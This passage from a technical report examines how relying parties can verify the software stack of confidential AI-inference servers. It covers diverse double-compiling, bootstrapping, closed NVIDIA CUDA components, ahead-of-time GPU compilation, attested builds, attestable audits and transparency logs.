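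David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a way to detect this with a second compiler. Let A be the binary of the compiler under suspicion and s its published source code. Let T be another compiler for the same language, with a different origin. T may be slow and produce poor code, as long as it can compile s correctly. Writing X(s) for the output when compiler X compiles s, the procedure is:

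1. Compute A(s) and check that it is identical to A. If a compiler cannot reproduce itself, the later comparison would fail for innocent reasons.
2. Compute B = T(s). Because T generates different machine code, B will not be identical to A. But if T is honest, B does what s says.
3. Compute C = B(s), using the new compiler to compile the same source again.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A was faithfully compiled from its source, A and B are two translations of the same source. They run different instructions but should behave the same, so they should produce the same file when they compile s. C must therefore equal A. If A contains Thompson's attack, C will lack the extra code, because nothing in s or T put it there. When A was compiled by an older version with different source code, step 1 uses the older binary and step 2 uses the older version's source instead.

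Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. A stray timestamp can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch does not prove an attack. A match means that A corresponds to its source unless T contains an attack that fits this source and produces the same changes. The relying party replaces trust in one compiler with the assumption that nobody has corrupted two unrelated compilers in the same way. If that assurance seems too weak, it can repeat the test with a third compiler. A backdoor written openly in s would pass the test, so reviewers have to find it in the source.

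### Starting from a program small enough to read

Instead of testing an inherited compiler, builders can do without one by bootstrapping. They start with a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte and use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source code. That tool builds the next one, also from source, and so on until they have a modern compiler.

Guix, a Linux distribution similar in design to Nix, has reduced its set of initial binaries in steps. According to Cascadian, the set was once 250 MB and later 145 MB, which is still far too much for anyone to audit. The present chain starts from hex0, a 357-byte program that converts hexadecimal digits into the bytes they represent. A builder can use it to produce hex1 and hex2, which add labels and addresses, and then M0, a simple assembler. The next programs are cc_x86, a compiler for a small part of C, and M2-Planet,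 which handles somewhat more of it. These lead to Mes, a C compiler with a Scheme interpreter, then to a patched copy of the small compiler TinyCC, old versions of GCC, and finally a current GCC and almost everything else.

Builders have obtained bit-for-bit identical copies of Mes on three different Linux distributions. This is a useful check because an attack hidden in one distribution's compiler would have made that copy differ from the others.

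Bootstrapping removes the need to trust an inherited compiler binary, whereas Wheeler's method only tests that binary. But someone has to review the source code of every intermediate tool, including old compilers that hardly anyone still reads. The seed also needs something to run on. The live-bootstrap project starts with a kernel and a small amount of source code, and others are working on versions that start from the firmware or directly on the hardware.

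Each programming language also needs its own bootstrapping path. Version 1.95 of the Rust compiler needs version 1.94 to compile it, which needs 1.93, and so on. mrustc, an independent compiler written in C++, can replace the older part of this chain. It used to compile versions only up to 1.54, which left 41 more compilers to build in sequence. Cascadian reports that it can now compile 1.90, which leaves five.

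For the relying party in an attested inference system, these methods are probably less urgent than fixing the ordinary failures that Wilde and colleagues found, since an operator who publishes no reference value has no need to corrupt a compiler. They matter more when one of the parties is a state that could plausibly corrupt a compiler. Both methods require the compiler's source code, so they cannot be used on NVIDIA's closed-source tools for compiling GPU code.

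## Which parts of the NVIDIA stack and the inference engines can be rebuilt from source

Several layers of GPU software lie between the kernel of a confidential virtual machine and the model it serves. NVIDIA publishes the source of some, and open-source projects maintain others, mainly PyTorch and the inference engines. NVIDIA releases the rest only as binaries. For each layer, a relying party needs to know whether outsiders can read the source, whether a rebuild would give the same bits, and what a malicious version could do.

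### Firmware and the kernel driver

Gu and colleagues identified several small processors on the H100 that run NVIDIA's own firmware. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source of any of this firmware, so nobody else can rebuild it. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware that loads later. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the card and manages its resources. A third processor, SEC2, decrypts incoming data, erases freed memory and checks signed commands.

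Outsiders do not know which processor switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation report. An NVIDIA talk attributes both tasks to the Foundation Security Processor, but NVIDIA's patents attribute them to SEC2. Gu and colleagues point out that the answer does not affect security, because users have to trust both processors.

Malicious firmware could expose everything on the card. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory. It relies on a firewall to keep the host out of a protected region, which the card's firmware helps set up. If the firmware left a gap, the host could read prompts and weights directly. The attestation report would still match the hashes that verifiers expect, because NVIDIA publishes those hashes as well as the firmware.

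The kernel driver is much easier to rebuild from source. *Kernel Modules* explains that NVIDIA publishes the source with every driver release. NVIDIA also offers a proprietary version, but it supports confidential computing only with the open one, so every confidential NVIDIA server already runs kernel modules that outsiders can read. To get identical bits, a reviewer needs the matching source release and the same kernel headers and compiler. An operator can make this easy by compiling the modules during the image build instead of using the precompiled copies in the installer.

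Opening the kernel modules revealed only some of the logic that controls the GPU, though. The modules work only on cards that have a GSP, which NVIDIA introduced with its Turing generation. The GSP took over initialisation and resource management from the kernel driver, so the logic for these tasks is now in closed firmware. Some of that firmware appears in the driver's published source as long arrays of numbers, which compile to the same bytes every time but don't show how the firmware works.

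### The libraries above the driver

Programs use an NVIDIA GPU through CUDA, the company's computing platform. An application calls the CUDA runtime, which calls a user-mode driver, which sends work to the card. The runtime and the user-mode driver are both closed source, and NVIDIA supplies the same user-mode files whichever kernel modules a customer installs.

Gu and colleagues examined six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. They could assess five, but rated the CUDA path "unknown" for both confidentiality and integrity. They could not observe what the user-mode driver did with its session keys, and they call their account of how CUDA protects the data "reasoned speculation". The CUDA path carries the most sensitive data, namely prompts, weights and GPU programs.

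The software is supposed to encrypt the data before it enters staging buffers in memory that the host can read. A malicious user-mode driver could leave an unencrypted copy of a prompt in one of these buffers. The driver would not need a network connection, and if it was part of the approved image, neither attestation report would show anything unusual.

Inference engines also use libraries for matrix multiplication and other common operations. NVIDIA's main ones, cuBLAS and cuDNN, are closed source. A malicious version could change a model's answers whenever a certain pattern of numbers appeared in the input. NVIDIA does publish the source code of CUTLASS, a collection of templates for writing such operations, and NCCL, which moves data between GPUs. An engine that uses CUTLASS instead of cuBLAS replaces a closed library with one that people can read, but someone has to do the tuning that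 cuBLAS includes. NVIDIA's inference engine TensorRT-LLM is also open source, but TensorRT, the optimiser it is named after, is proprietary.

Even open GPU code passes through a closed tool before it runs on the card. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz et al., 2026) describes the two steps. A compiler first translates the source into PTX, an instruction set for a virtual GPU. NVIDIA's closed assembler, `ptxas`, then translates PTX into SASS, the machine code of a particular GPU generation. Like the compiler in Thompson's attack, `ptxas` could insert a backdoor that does not appear in the source.

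Two people with the same copy of NVIDIA's tools can still check each other's builds. NVIDIA's compiler has a documented option, `--frandom-seed`, that replaces the random numbers it otherwise uses in the names it generates. If the two binaries match, that shows this source and this closed compiler produced them. A suspicious reviewer could also disassemble the binary, but this is slow for a library with thousands of GPU programs.

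PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang are open source. Much of their code is Python, which doesn't need to be rebuilt because the files in the image are the source. The compiled parts need NVIDIA's compiler and link to NVIDIA's libraries. Nix, for example, can compile PyTorch from source but downloads those libraries as binaries with fixed hashes. Of all the layers, a malicious engine could do harm most easily because it handles every prompt and answer as plain text, but its code is also the easiest for reviewers to read.

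| Layer | Source public? | Can outsiders rebuild it? | What a malicious version could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | No | No | Open GPU memory to the host |
| Kernel modules | Yes, apart from embedded firmware | Yes, with the same kernel and compiler | Copy the keys and all data in the virtual machine |
| User-mode driver and CUDA runtime | No | No | Leave prompts unencrypted in shared memory |
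| cuBLAS, cuDNN | No | No | Change results for chosen inputs |
| NCCL, CUTLASS | Yes | Yes, with NVIDIA's compiler | Copy or change data in use on the GPUs |
| `ptxas` | No | No | Add instructions to any GPU program |
| PyTorch | Yes | Yes, with NVIDIA's compiler and libraries | Read or change anything the model computes |
| vLLM, SGLang | Yes | As for PyTorch | Record or change prompts and answers |

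A "yes" in the third column means that outsiders have what they need to try rebuilding the component, whether or not anyone has matched a particular release bit for bit.

### Repeatable images with closed files inside

Suppose an image contains ten files. The build compiles nine from source and downloads the tenth, a closed library that its publisher shipped with a backdoor. Two reviewers who follow the build instructions download the same backdoored file and get identical images. The match proves that the image contains that exact library, but it does not show what the library does.

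This image would count as reproduced by the standard of Wilde and colleagues. A FOSDEM talk (2024) warned that, without reproducible builds, relying parties can check only that a vendor's reference value is authentic. That warning still applies to every closed file in an otherwise reproducible image.

Tinfoil, for example, builds its image from inputs with fixed versions so that anyone can reproduce it byte for byte. It chose Ubuntu as the base because GPU workloads need Ubuntu's broad range of drivers and packages. The machine runs vLLM on NVIDIA GPUs, and CUDA programs need the closed user-mode driver, so Tinfoil's claim in its overview of verification that "all the code running inside the enclave" is open source cannot be literally true. It would be more accurate to say that Tinfoil publishes its own code and the full recipe for the image.

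COCOON builds on Debian, partly because Debian's repositories include NVIDIA's drivers. Debian keeps the closed-source parts in its "non-free" section, and their source package contains NVIDIA's prebuilt binaries, so rebuilding it only repacks them. COCOON discloses that its users have to trust Intel's hardware and attestation service, Debian's build tools, and NVIDIA's hardware, firmware and attestation service. Its GPU documentation does not list the CUDA libraries, although they handle prompts after decryption.

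*OpenPcc* (2026) proposes a design for confidential inference on ordinary commercial hardware and grades it alongside six others. To earn full marks for reproducible builds, an operator must publish the source and build configuration of every binary inside the trust boundary. Apple's Private Cloud Compute gets half marks because Apple publishes its images but only part of the source. Google's and Anthropic's designs get no marks. *OpenPcc* gives its own design full marks, but the prototype runs vLLM on an H100, so its trust boundary includes firmware and libraries whose source only NVIDIA has. By the paper's own definition, the design seems to deserve the same half marks as Apple's.

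A reproducible image is still useful when some of its contents are closed-source. The operator cannot substitute a modified CUDA library without being detected, and anyone can check that the file in the image is the one NVIDIA distributes to everybody. If researchers later find a flaw in that version, customers will know which machines had it.

### GPU code generated after start-up

A closed-source library can at least be hashed in advance, but some of the code that runs on an inference server's GPUs does not exist until the server starts.

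The simplest case is PTX. A program can include machine code for several GPU generations, with PTX as a fallback for newer ones. If none of the machine code runs on the GPU, the driver compiles the PTX at run time, which NVIDIA calls just-in-time compilation.

Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programs (unrelated to NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server), compiles each program when an engine first calls it. Its compiler is open source, but it produces PTX and then runs a copy of `ptxas` that comes with the package. PyTorch's `torch.compile`, which vLLM uses to speed up inference, traces the model's operations, merges those that can run together, and generates new Triton code for them, which Triton then compiles.

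Autotuning makes the result harder to predict. The software compiles several versions of an operation, for example with different block sizes, times each one on the card and keeps the fastest. Small timing differences can lead two identical servers to choose different versions, which may add numbers in a different order. The order matters because of rounding. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 gives 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Two honest servers with the same measurement can therefore give slightly different results, and occasionally a different word in the answer.

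In all these cases the measurement covers the generator but usually not its output. If the measured image contains the compiler, its settings and the model code, the output can only be what they produce. A reviewer who trusts the generator therefore has reason to trust the output, although this argument has weak points.

Engines often save compiled code to disk so that the next start is faster, and they run whatever is there. COCOON treats cache directories as unmeasured settings that cannot affect correctness. That would be true of a cache of model weights that dm-verity checks, but not of a cache of compiled GPU code on a disk that the host supplies.

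The GPU also does little to restrict what it runs. Lindenmeier and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's GPU memory has no permission bit to separate data from code, so a GPU can execute instructions from ordinary writable memory. The CUDA runtime does not check that it is sending the GPU the intended program. An attacker who broke into the engine could replace one GPU program with another, and a monitor would be unlikely to flag the change because the server routinely compiles code.

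### Compiling ahead of time

The remedy is to compile everything while building the image. The builder produces machine code for one exact GPU model and puts it in the read-only file system, where the launch measurement covers it through dm-verity. The image leaves out the compilers, including the separate library that the driver uses to compile PTX. The engine has to run with `torch.compile` off or with a complete, read-only cache. Any operation that the builder forgot to compile will cause an error instead of producing unmeasured code.

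Autotuning can also be done at build time. Someone runs it once, writes the chosen options to a file and publishes that file with the source. Later builders use the recorded options, so they don't need to run the timing tests or have the same card.

This approach has several drawbacks. SASS is specific to a GPU generation, so an operator with both Hopper and Blackwell cards needs at least two sets of machine code, and both need review. Inference servers handle requests of many lengths and batch sizes, and the builder must decide in advance which to optimise for. Other sizes will run more slowly or not at all. Every update to the model or engine requires another long build. An operator who turns off `torch.compile` avoids some of this work but loses speed on every request. These drawbacks may be too great for a commercial service with frequent releases, but they seem modest for two parties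 that plan to use one fixed model on one type of card and want to know in advance what code will run.

If the set of programs is fixed, software can also check each one at launch. WarpGuard, which Lindenmeier and colleagues tested on a small embedded NVIDIA computer, lists which programs each point in the application may start, hashes every program at launch and reports the hash to a verifier. It does not cover code generated at run time, so it would suit only an engine compiled ahead of time. It also trusts the operating system, the drivers and CUDA. As described, the hash covers the position and type of each instruction, so an attacker who changed only a constant might evade the check.

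Ahead-of-time compilation still requires the closed-source `ptxas`, but `ptxas` then runs during the build. Several parties can therefore run it separately, compare the results and inspect the machine code before anyone uses it.

### Is closed firmware acceptable if everyone has the same copy?

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct defence of closed firmware. It describes a pilot in which outside evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 in Google's cloud, without showing Google their prompts or receiving the model's weights. According to the paper, every layer of the software comes from public source except the processor's microcode and security firmware. It gives three reasons to accept this exception: users already have to trust the chip maker, because it signs the attestation; a verifier can reject firmware below a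 chosen version; and the firmware is "identical for every user of the hardware", so an operator cannot use it to target one victim.

The exception covers only AMD's and Intel's firmware, which is too little for the pilot machine because its H100 also needs NVIDIA's firmware and user-mode driver. The argument for the exception may still extend to these.

A cloud operator cannot sign an altered version of the GPU firmware, and Gu and colleagues found that the card derives its attestation key partly from measurements of that firmware. However, the firmware is identical only within a version, and NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* covers many combinations of GPU, VBIOS and driver. An operator could therefore put one customer on an old version with a known flaw. The customer can prevent this by requiring particular versions.

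The hardware does not guarantee that every deployment uses the same CUDA libraries, because the operator chooses which files go into the image. A reviewer has to compare the libraries' hashes with those of NVIDIA's public downloads.

With these checks, the argument holds for an ordinary customer who distrusts a cloud operator, because the operator would need NVIDIA's help and NVIDIA would be risking its reputation for one customer's prompts. The argument is much weaker if the operator also makes the chips. *OpenPcc* criticises Apple's system because Apple both runs the service and vouches for the hardware.

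Even if every card runs identical firmware, that firmware could still behave differently for different users. It could contain a dormant function that activates only on a card with a certain serial number, or after a secret sequence of messages. Nothing suggests that such a function exists, but the host has ways to send such a sequence. Gu and colleagues found that the host can alter the unencrypted positions in the queues that carry commands to the GSP. They also read the card's control registers from the host in confidential mode, and 1,042 of about 4.2 million reads returned non-zero values. NVIDIA does not document what most of these registers do.

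Cryptography has a precedent. In 2006 the US standards agency published a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. It withdrew its recommendation in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had put a backdoor in the generator. The algorithm was the same for everyone, but only someone who knew a secret number could exploit the weakness.

This matters most when the chip maker's own government is one of the parties. Suppose the United States and China let a shared AI verifier, running on NVIDIA hardware, examine confidential material from both and report an agreed finding to each. Trask and colleagues assume that the compute provider and the chip maker will not collude. China would have little reason to accept that assumption, since the US government could pressure NVIDIA or learn about flaws before the public did. NVIDIA could also sign special firmware for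 that one machine and publish matching reference values.

The parties could guard against firmware made specially for their cards by agreeing on a version already in wide use, recording its hashes in advance and picking cards at random from commercial stock. But comparing hashes cannot reveal a dormant function that is present in every card. The US government would have some reason not to want such a function, because US agencies and companies use the same cards, though a backdoor that needs a secret key would reduce the risk to them. Checking that firmware is uniform therefore protects well against a dishonest cloud operator but poorly against a state with influence over the manufacturer.

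### Open drivers and AMD

Volunteers and companies have written other open kernel drivers for NVIDIA cards, including Nouveau and the newer Nova, which is written in Rust. According to a 2025 summary on daily.dev, a news aggregator, an NVIDIA engineer helps to maintain Nova. In the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, NVIDIA describes its help for Nouveau as "pretty modest" and recommends its own open kernel modules with its closed user-mode driver, which cannot currently run on Nouveau. Nova does not remove the firmware problem either, since the Linux kernel documentation's *TLV Tags in Nova Firmware Images* requires each image to contain the firmware binary or name a file that does.

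These kernel drivers thus replace a layer that is already open, whereas NVK replaces the closed user-mode driver and has its own open compiler for NVIDIA's machine code. NVK supports Vulkan, a standard graphics and computing interface, but not CUDA, so it cannot run vLLM's CUDA code. With a smaller engine that supports Vulkan, such as llama.cpp, a server could in principle run open code from the engine down to the firmware. For confidential use, someone would first have to add the encrypted data paths that Gu and colleagues could not observe inside CUDA.

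ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, is much more open. AMD publishes the source code for the kernel driver, the runtime, the main maths libraries and the communication library. The compiler is based on the open-source LLVM project and produces GPU machine code directly, so there is no closed equivalent of `ptxas`. PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang all support ROCm. Outsiders could rebuild nearly everything above the firmware, which AMD, like NVIDIA, distributes as signed binaries.

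Open software is of little use if the host can read the GPU's memory. Tinfoil, COCOON, OpenPcc and the pilot by Trask and colleagues all use NVIDIA cards. Before switching to AMD, a relying party would have to establish that the particular accelerator can keep the host from reading its memory and attest to its own state. Two rival governments that chose AMD hardware could review the compiler and libraries. But AMD, like NVIDIA, is an American company, so the US government would still have influence over the maker of the firmware.

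## Building inside attested hardware when a rebuild cannot be compared

Outsiders cannot rebuild NVIDIA's closed CUDA libraries because they do not have the source code. Wilde and colleagues found that even with the source, a rebuild often fails to match the original. Some builds are impossible to repeat exactly. For example, a phone's firmware image may contain a boot loader that the developer signs halfway through the build. The signature usually depends on a secret key and a fresh random number, so nobody else can recreate the signature or the image.

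An attested build removes the need to compare a rebuilt binary with the original. The compiler runs inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a statement that a specific source produced a specific binary. The relying party then checks the signature instead of recompiling the source.

### How an attested build works

The fullest design comes from Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*. It assumes that the build runs on a rented machine and that neither the build service nor the cloud provider can be trusted. The steps are:

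1. A program on the host starts a new TEE from a public, open-source build image. The image contains the compilers, so its measurement covers them.
2. Inside the TEE, a small program called the Enclave Client starts a sandbox, an isolated area for running code that may be hostile.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build scripts, hashes them, and passes the hash to the Enclave Client. It has not yet run any of the downloaded code.
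4. The Enclave Client stores the hash and refuses to accept another one during this build.
5. The sandbox runs the build scripts and reports the hash of the finished program.
6. The Enclave Client asks the hardware to sign the build image's measurement, the source hash and the output hash together.
7. The host adds the signed certificate to a transparency log, a public record designed so that its operator cannot secretly change or remove entries. The developer can also distribute the certificate with the program. The TEE is used for only one build.

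To verify the program, the relying party hashes it and compares the result with the certificate. It also checks the hardware's signature, the build image's measurement and the log entry.

The sandbox is necessary because the TEE protects its contents only from the outside. It does not stop one program inside from interfering with another, and the launch measurement would not change if that happened.

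### Why the source hash must come first

A build script can run any command, so once it starts, nothing in the sandbox can be trusted. Suppose a developer submits source code whose hash is 31. Its build script compiles a backdoored program, then replaces the source with a clean version whose hash is 64. If the sandbox hashed the source after the build, the certificate would link the backdoored program to source 64, and reviewers who read source 64 would find nothing wrong. The Enclave Client holds the hash 31 before the build starts, so the certificate identifies the source that was used.

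The output hash can safely come from the untrusted sandbox. If the script reports a false hash, it will not match the program the relying party receives, and the certificate will be useless.

A correct certificate does not show that the build scripts are harmless. A script could download a finished program and present it as the output, and the certificate would accurately link that script to that program. Hugenroth and colleagues' design allows internet access during the build, so reviewers have to read the scripts and check that they pin every download to a hash. The sandbox can also keep an attested log of all network traffic.

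An attested build would have made the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, easier to detect. The release archive contained a malicious file that the attacker had left out of the public repository. To get a certificate for that archive, the attacker would have had to put the file in a repository, and the certificate would have included that repository's hash.

### What the prototype built, and what the formal model proves

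The prototype has fewer than 5,000 lines of code, mostly in Rust. It runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines, which rely on trusted components outside the main processor. Hugenroth and colleagues consider this slightly weaker than SEV-SNP or TDX. The prototype works with GitHub Actions, a common service for automatic builds, and a typical project needs changes to fewer than ten lines of its configuration.

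The researchers built 11 programs without changing their source code. Five were Debian packages that still did not build reproducibly, including the text editor Neovim. The others included the Linux kernel and the large C compiler Clang. The table compares an ordinary build server with two versions of the prototype, one sandboxed with a standard container and the other with gVisor, which is stricter and intercepts every request to the operating system.

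| Build | Ordinary server | TEE, standard container | TEE, gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 programs | 82 min | 94 min (+14%) | 134 min (+62%) |
| Clang, compilation only | 54 min | 63 min (+18%) | 79 min (+48%) |
| Neovim, compilation only | 185 s | 167 s (−10%) | 312 s (+69%) |
| iPXE (network boot firmware), compilation only | 53 s | 49 s (−8%) | 196 s (+271%) |

Starting the TEE takes another 42 seconds on average, which the totals exclude. A build service can hide this delay by starting some TEEs in advance. Some small programs compiled faster in the TEE, probably because its files are all in memory. The paper's abstract reports the 14% figure, but a relying party that distrusts the author of the build scripts needs the stronger sandbox and should probably plan for 62%.

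Hugenroth and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on security protocols. They considered four kinds of attack: altering the source, altering the output, altering the build image, and passing off a copied repository as the original. In each case, Tamarin found an attack when the model left out the relevant check and none when the model included it. The proof therefore supports the order of the steps and the choice of values to sign. It assumes that the TEE and the log work correctly. It does not cover the prototype's code, the sandbox software or the compiler, so a bug that let a build script escape the sandbox could still defeat the whole scheme.

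### Kettle and builds from confidential source

A relying party also needs a reference value for the build image. If the build service supplies that value, the relying party still has to trust the service. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first image with a reproducible build, but leave this for later work. Kettle, an open-source build tool from the company Confidential.ai, has a reproducible virtual machine image, so anyone can rebuild it from source and calculate its launch measurement. Only this image then has to be reproducible, rather than every program built with it.

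Kettle runs on SEV-SNP and TDX. It hashes the source, dependencies and compilers, and combines the hashes into a tree with one root, much as dm-verity does for a disk. After the build, it writes a document containing the root, the list of dependencies and the output hashes. It puts the hash of this document in the user-data field of the attestation report, along with a nonce from whoever requested the build. A developer can keep the list of dependencies private and still prove that the build used a particular one by revealing only that dependency's path through the tree.

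In the ordinary mode, the host can read the source code. *Kettle* also describes a confidential mode with three stages:

1. The developer sends the host a nonce, which the host must enter in a field that the processor fixes before the virtual machine starts. The machine creates a key for an encrypted connection and obtains an attestation report that covers the key and the nonce.
2. The developer checks that the report is genuine, that the measurement belongs to an approved Kettle release, and that the nonce is the right one. If anything is wrong, the developer stops without having sent any source code.
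3. The developer sends the source over a connection that ends inside the virtual machine. Kettle builds it and obtains a second report covering the result.

Relying parties check the second report exactly as they would for an open-source build, and the host sees only encrypted data.

Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox, so build scripts run in the same virtual machine as Kettle. A script that gained full privileges there could probably alter Kettle's records, or get the processor to sign a false document under the correct launch measurement. The paper treats the sandbox as extra hardening that the chain of evidence does not depend on. That seems too optimistic when the source code is confidential, because outsiders cannot read the scripts and the developer who wrote them may be the one they distrust.

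Git, the version-control system most projects use, identifies files by their SHA-1 hashes, and researchers have shown that someone can create two different files with the same hash. A dishonest developer could give reviewers a clean file and use a malicious one with the same hash in the build. Kettle records Git's hashes for the commit and the file tree, but Git calculates both from the hashes of the individual files, so neither would reveal the swap. The paper proposes hashing every file separately with a stronger function, which would prevent this substitution.

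### Learning a verdict without seeing the code

A certificate for secret source code shows which source a program came from, but does not show outsiders what that source does. They could rely on a trusted person who has read it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes using automated checks instead. A second TEE receives the same source, runs the checks, and signs the source hash together with the checks' settings and verdict.

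This is a form of property-based attestation, which Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble set out in 2004. They argued that a relying party cares about a program's properties, while a hash only identifies the program. Earlier schemes needed someone trusted to inspect and certify the code. In Imamura's design, a program does the certifying. The relying party can calculate the measurements of both this program and the one that runs the build, because the source or binary of each is public.

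The relying party compares two certificates with the measurement of the running program. In this example, short numbers stand for the hashes:

| Evidence | Source | Build settings | Program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build certificate | 31 | 08 | 77 | |
| Audit certificate | 31 | 08 | | No problems found |
| Attestation of the running program | | | 77 | |

The shared source hash and build settings link the audit verdict to the build, and the program's hash links the build to the server. If the developer had clean source audited and then ran a program built from different source, the source hashes would not match. The relying party sees the verdict, the audit settings and several hashes, but never the code.

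The same method works for private model weights, with a benchmark in place of the code checks. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a similar name, tested this on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Running the model on CPUs in Nitro Enclaves cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU.

Imamura's own proof of concept is much smaller. It checks a Python script's syntax and scans it with Bandit, which looks for known insecure patterns in Python code. Both steps run in Intel SGX on a Microsoft Azure machine, and the output is a signed report containing the script's hash and the findings. The prototype produces this audit certificate but does not include the build or the relying party's checks of the full chain. It shows that an existing tool can run in a TEE with little adaptation, but does not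 test the method on compiled code or on anything as large as a CUDA library.

### How far a clean verdict falls short of safety

The meaning of a verdict depends on the tool. A proof checker can establish that a program satisfies a written specification, although the specification may omit something important. Fuzzing feeds a program many unusual inputs, and a pass shows only that none of those inputs caused a failure. A scanner like Bandit finds patterns that someone has written a rule for, so it would probably miss a library that used ordinary code to copy prompts into the wrong buffer.

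A developer may also run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, as Imamura points out, so the relying party should specify the checks and settings in advance. Even then, a dishonest developer could privately use the same public tools to adjust a backdoor until none of them flagged it. A clean audit is therefore better evidence that the developer avoided careless mistakes than that it hid nothing deliberately.

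An audit that examines only the application's own source also leaves out the libraries that the program loads when it runs. The server's measurement has to cover those libraries, and they need their own audits.

### Comparison with reproducible builds

| | Reproducible build | Attested build |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the source | Anyone who rebuilds the program | The developer and the TEE |
| What the relying party must trust | The compiler, and either its own machine or an honest rebuilder | The compiler, the TEE's maker, the build image and the sandbox |
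| Cost to the developer | Removing every cause of variation, and keeping new ones out | A few lines of configuration and 14% to 62% longer builds |
| Time to verify | A full rebuild | A signature check and a few hash comparisons |
| If someone later breaks the TEE | The evidence from the rebuild still stands | Revoke the certificate and build again |

An attested build may not require users of an attested inference server to trust another company, because the server already depends on AMD or Intel. But it lacks the independent check that a reproducible build allows. People can repeat a reproducible build on any suitable computer, including one made by a company with no connection to the server.

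Recovery from attacks on the hardware is the main weakness of attested builds. In the BadRAM attack of 2025, researchers altered a chip on the memory module so that an AMD TEE could report one image while running another. The attack could not falsify the firmware version in the report, so after AMD's fix, relying parties could reject certificates from older firmware. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that such attacks are hard to use against builds because the attacker must be active during the build.

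This argument does not apply to a stolen signing key, because the thief can forge a certificate at any time. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from current TEEs with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the machine. After a theft, the developer has to repeat the build on sound hardware. If the new program differs by even one bit, the server's measurement changes, and every relying party needs a new reference value. A reproducible build would produce the same program, so only the certificate would need replacing.

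The two methods can also be combined. Hugenroth and colleagues propose running one reproducible build in TEEs from several makers. If the outputs match, an attacker would have had to compromise every TEE to falsify the result. This is the strongest of these arrangements for open-source software, but it suits secret source code less well because a single broken TEE is enough to leak the code, as Schnabl and colleagues note about material in confidential audits.

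Cryptography may eventually remove the need for trusted hardware. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) ran a small C compiler inside a system that produces a mathematical proof of each step. They successfully compiled 200 randomly generated programs and 52 files from two cryptographic libraries. For the random programs, the median compilation took 79 seconds instead of 0.009, about 8,600 times longer, and checking the proof took another 50 seconds. Anyone with the source can recompile files this small faster than they can check the proof. The method might suit small pieces of secret code, but it is far too slow for an inference server's software.

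### Which method suits closed CUDA libraries

Reproducible builds are better for the open parts of an inference server, such as NVIDIA's kernel modules, the inference engine and the system image. If an open component does not build identically each time, the operator can use an attested build without anyone's permission.

An attested build from confidential source is the only one of these methods that could currently work for cuBLAS, cuDNN, the CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver. NVIDIA would have to take part because nobody else can submit the source. It could send the source to a build TEE and an audit TEE, then publish both certificates with each release. The finished libraries are already public, so anyone could hash the copy in a server's image and compare it with the build certificate. The build image would have to include the closed-source assembler `ptxas`, and NVIDIA could provide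 a certificate for that too.

Either host would be an awkward choice. If NVIDIA ran the machines, it would have physical access to the hardware that attests to its own builds. If a cloud provider ran them, the secrecy of NVIDIA's source code would depend on TEEs from AMD or Intel, which both sell competing GPUs.

The certificates would show that nobody had altered the library during the build. They would also commit NVIDIA to one exact version of the source, which outside experts could later inspect under a confidentiality agreement. An audit could then check, for example, whether prompts can reach shared memory without passing through the encryption code, which Gu and colleagues could not determine from outside. Taint analysis, which tracks where data can flow through a program, is designed for such questions, but nobody has shown that it gives reliable answers for code as large and specialised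 as CUDA's.

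## Public logs of released binaries

Reproducible and attested builds link a binary to its source code, but neither ensures that every customer gets the same binary. An operator could write a special version of its inference server for one customer, compile it properly and sign it like any other release.

*Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, describes how such a targeted build might work. A service provider or cloud company, perhaps under government pressure, sends one user's requests to a TEE running a modified version of the service that also forwards the user's input to a third party. The provider signs this version and presents it as a security update. The hardware attests it correctly, the signature is valid and the answers look the same, so the user is unlikely to notice. Everyone else, including any reviewers, gets the normal version.

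A transparency log makes this attack detectable if the user's software rejects any measurement without proof that it is in the log. The victim's software then won't connect to the special build unless the operator logs it, which adds an extra release with the operator's signature to the public record, where anyone may ask what it is for.

The idea of logging binaries publicly comes from web security. Certificate authorities vouch for websites' encryption keys, and a dishonest authority could issue a false certificate and show it to a single victim. Certificate Transparency logs make such certificates public. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues report that these logs hold more than 10 billion certificates and that some authorities have lost their trusted status for breaking the rules. Google's *Transparent Logging* is a guide to Trillian, a project that extends the method to any kind of data.

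### Proving that an entry is in the log

A phone or browser can't download billions of entries to look for one, so the log arranges its entries in a hash tree. The tree is like the one dm-verity builds over disk blocks, except that each hash covers two items instead of 128. The log operator signs the root of the tree together with the number of entries.

Suppose a log holds eight releases and uses the toy hash from the boot example. The hash joins two two-digit numbers, an operation written ||, and takes the remainder after division by 97.

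| Level of the tree | Values |
|---|---|
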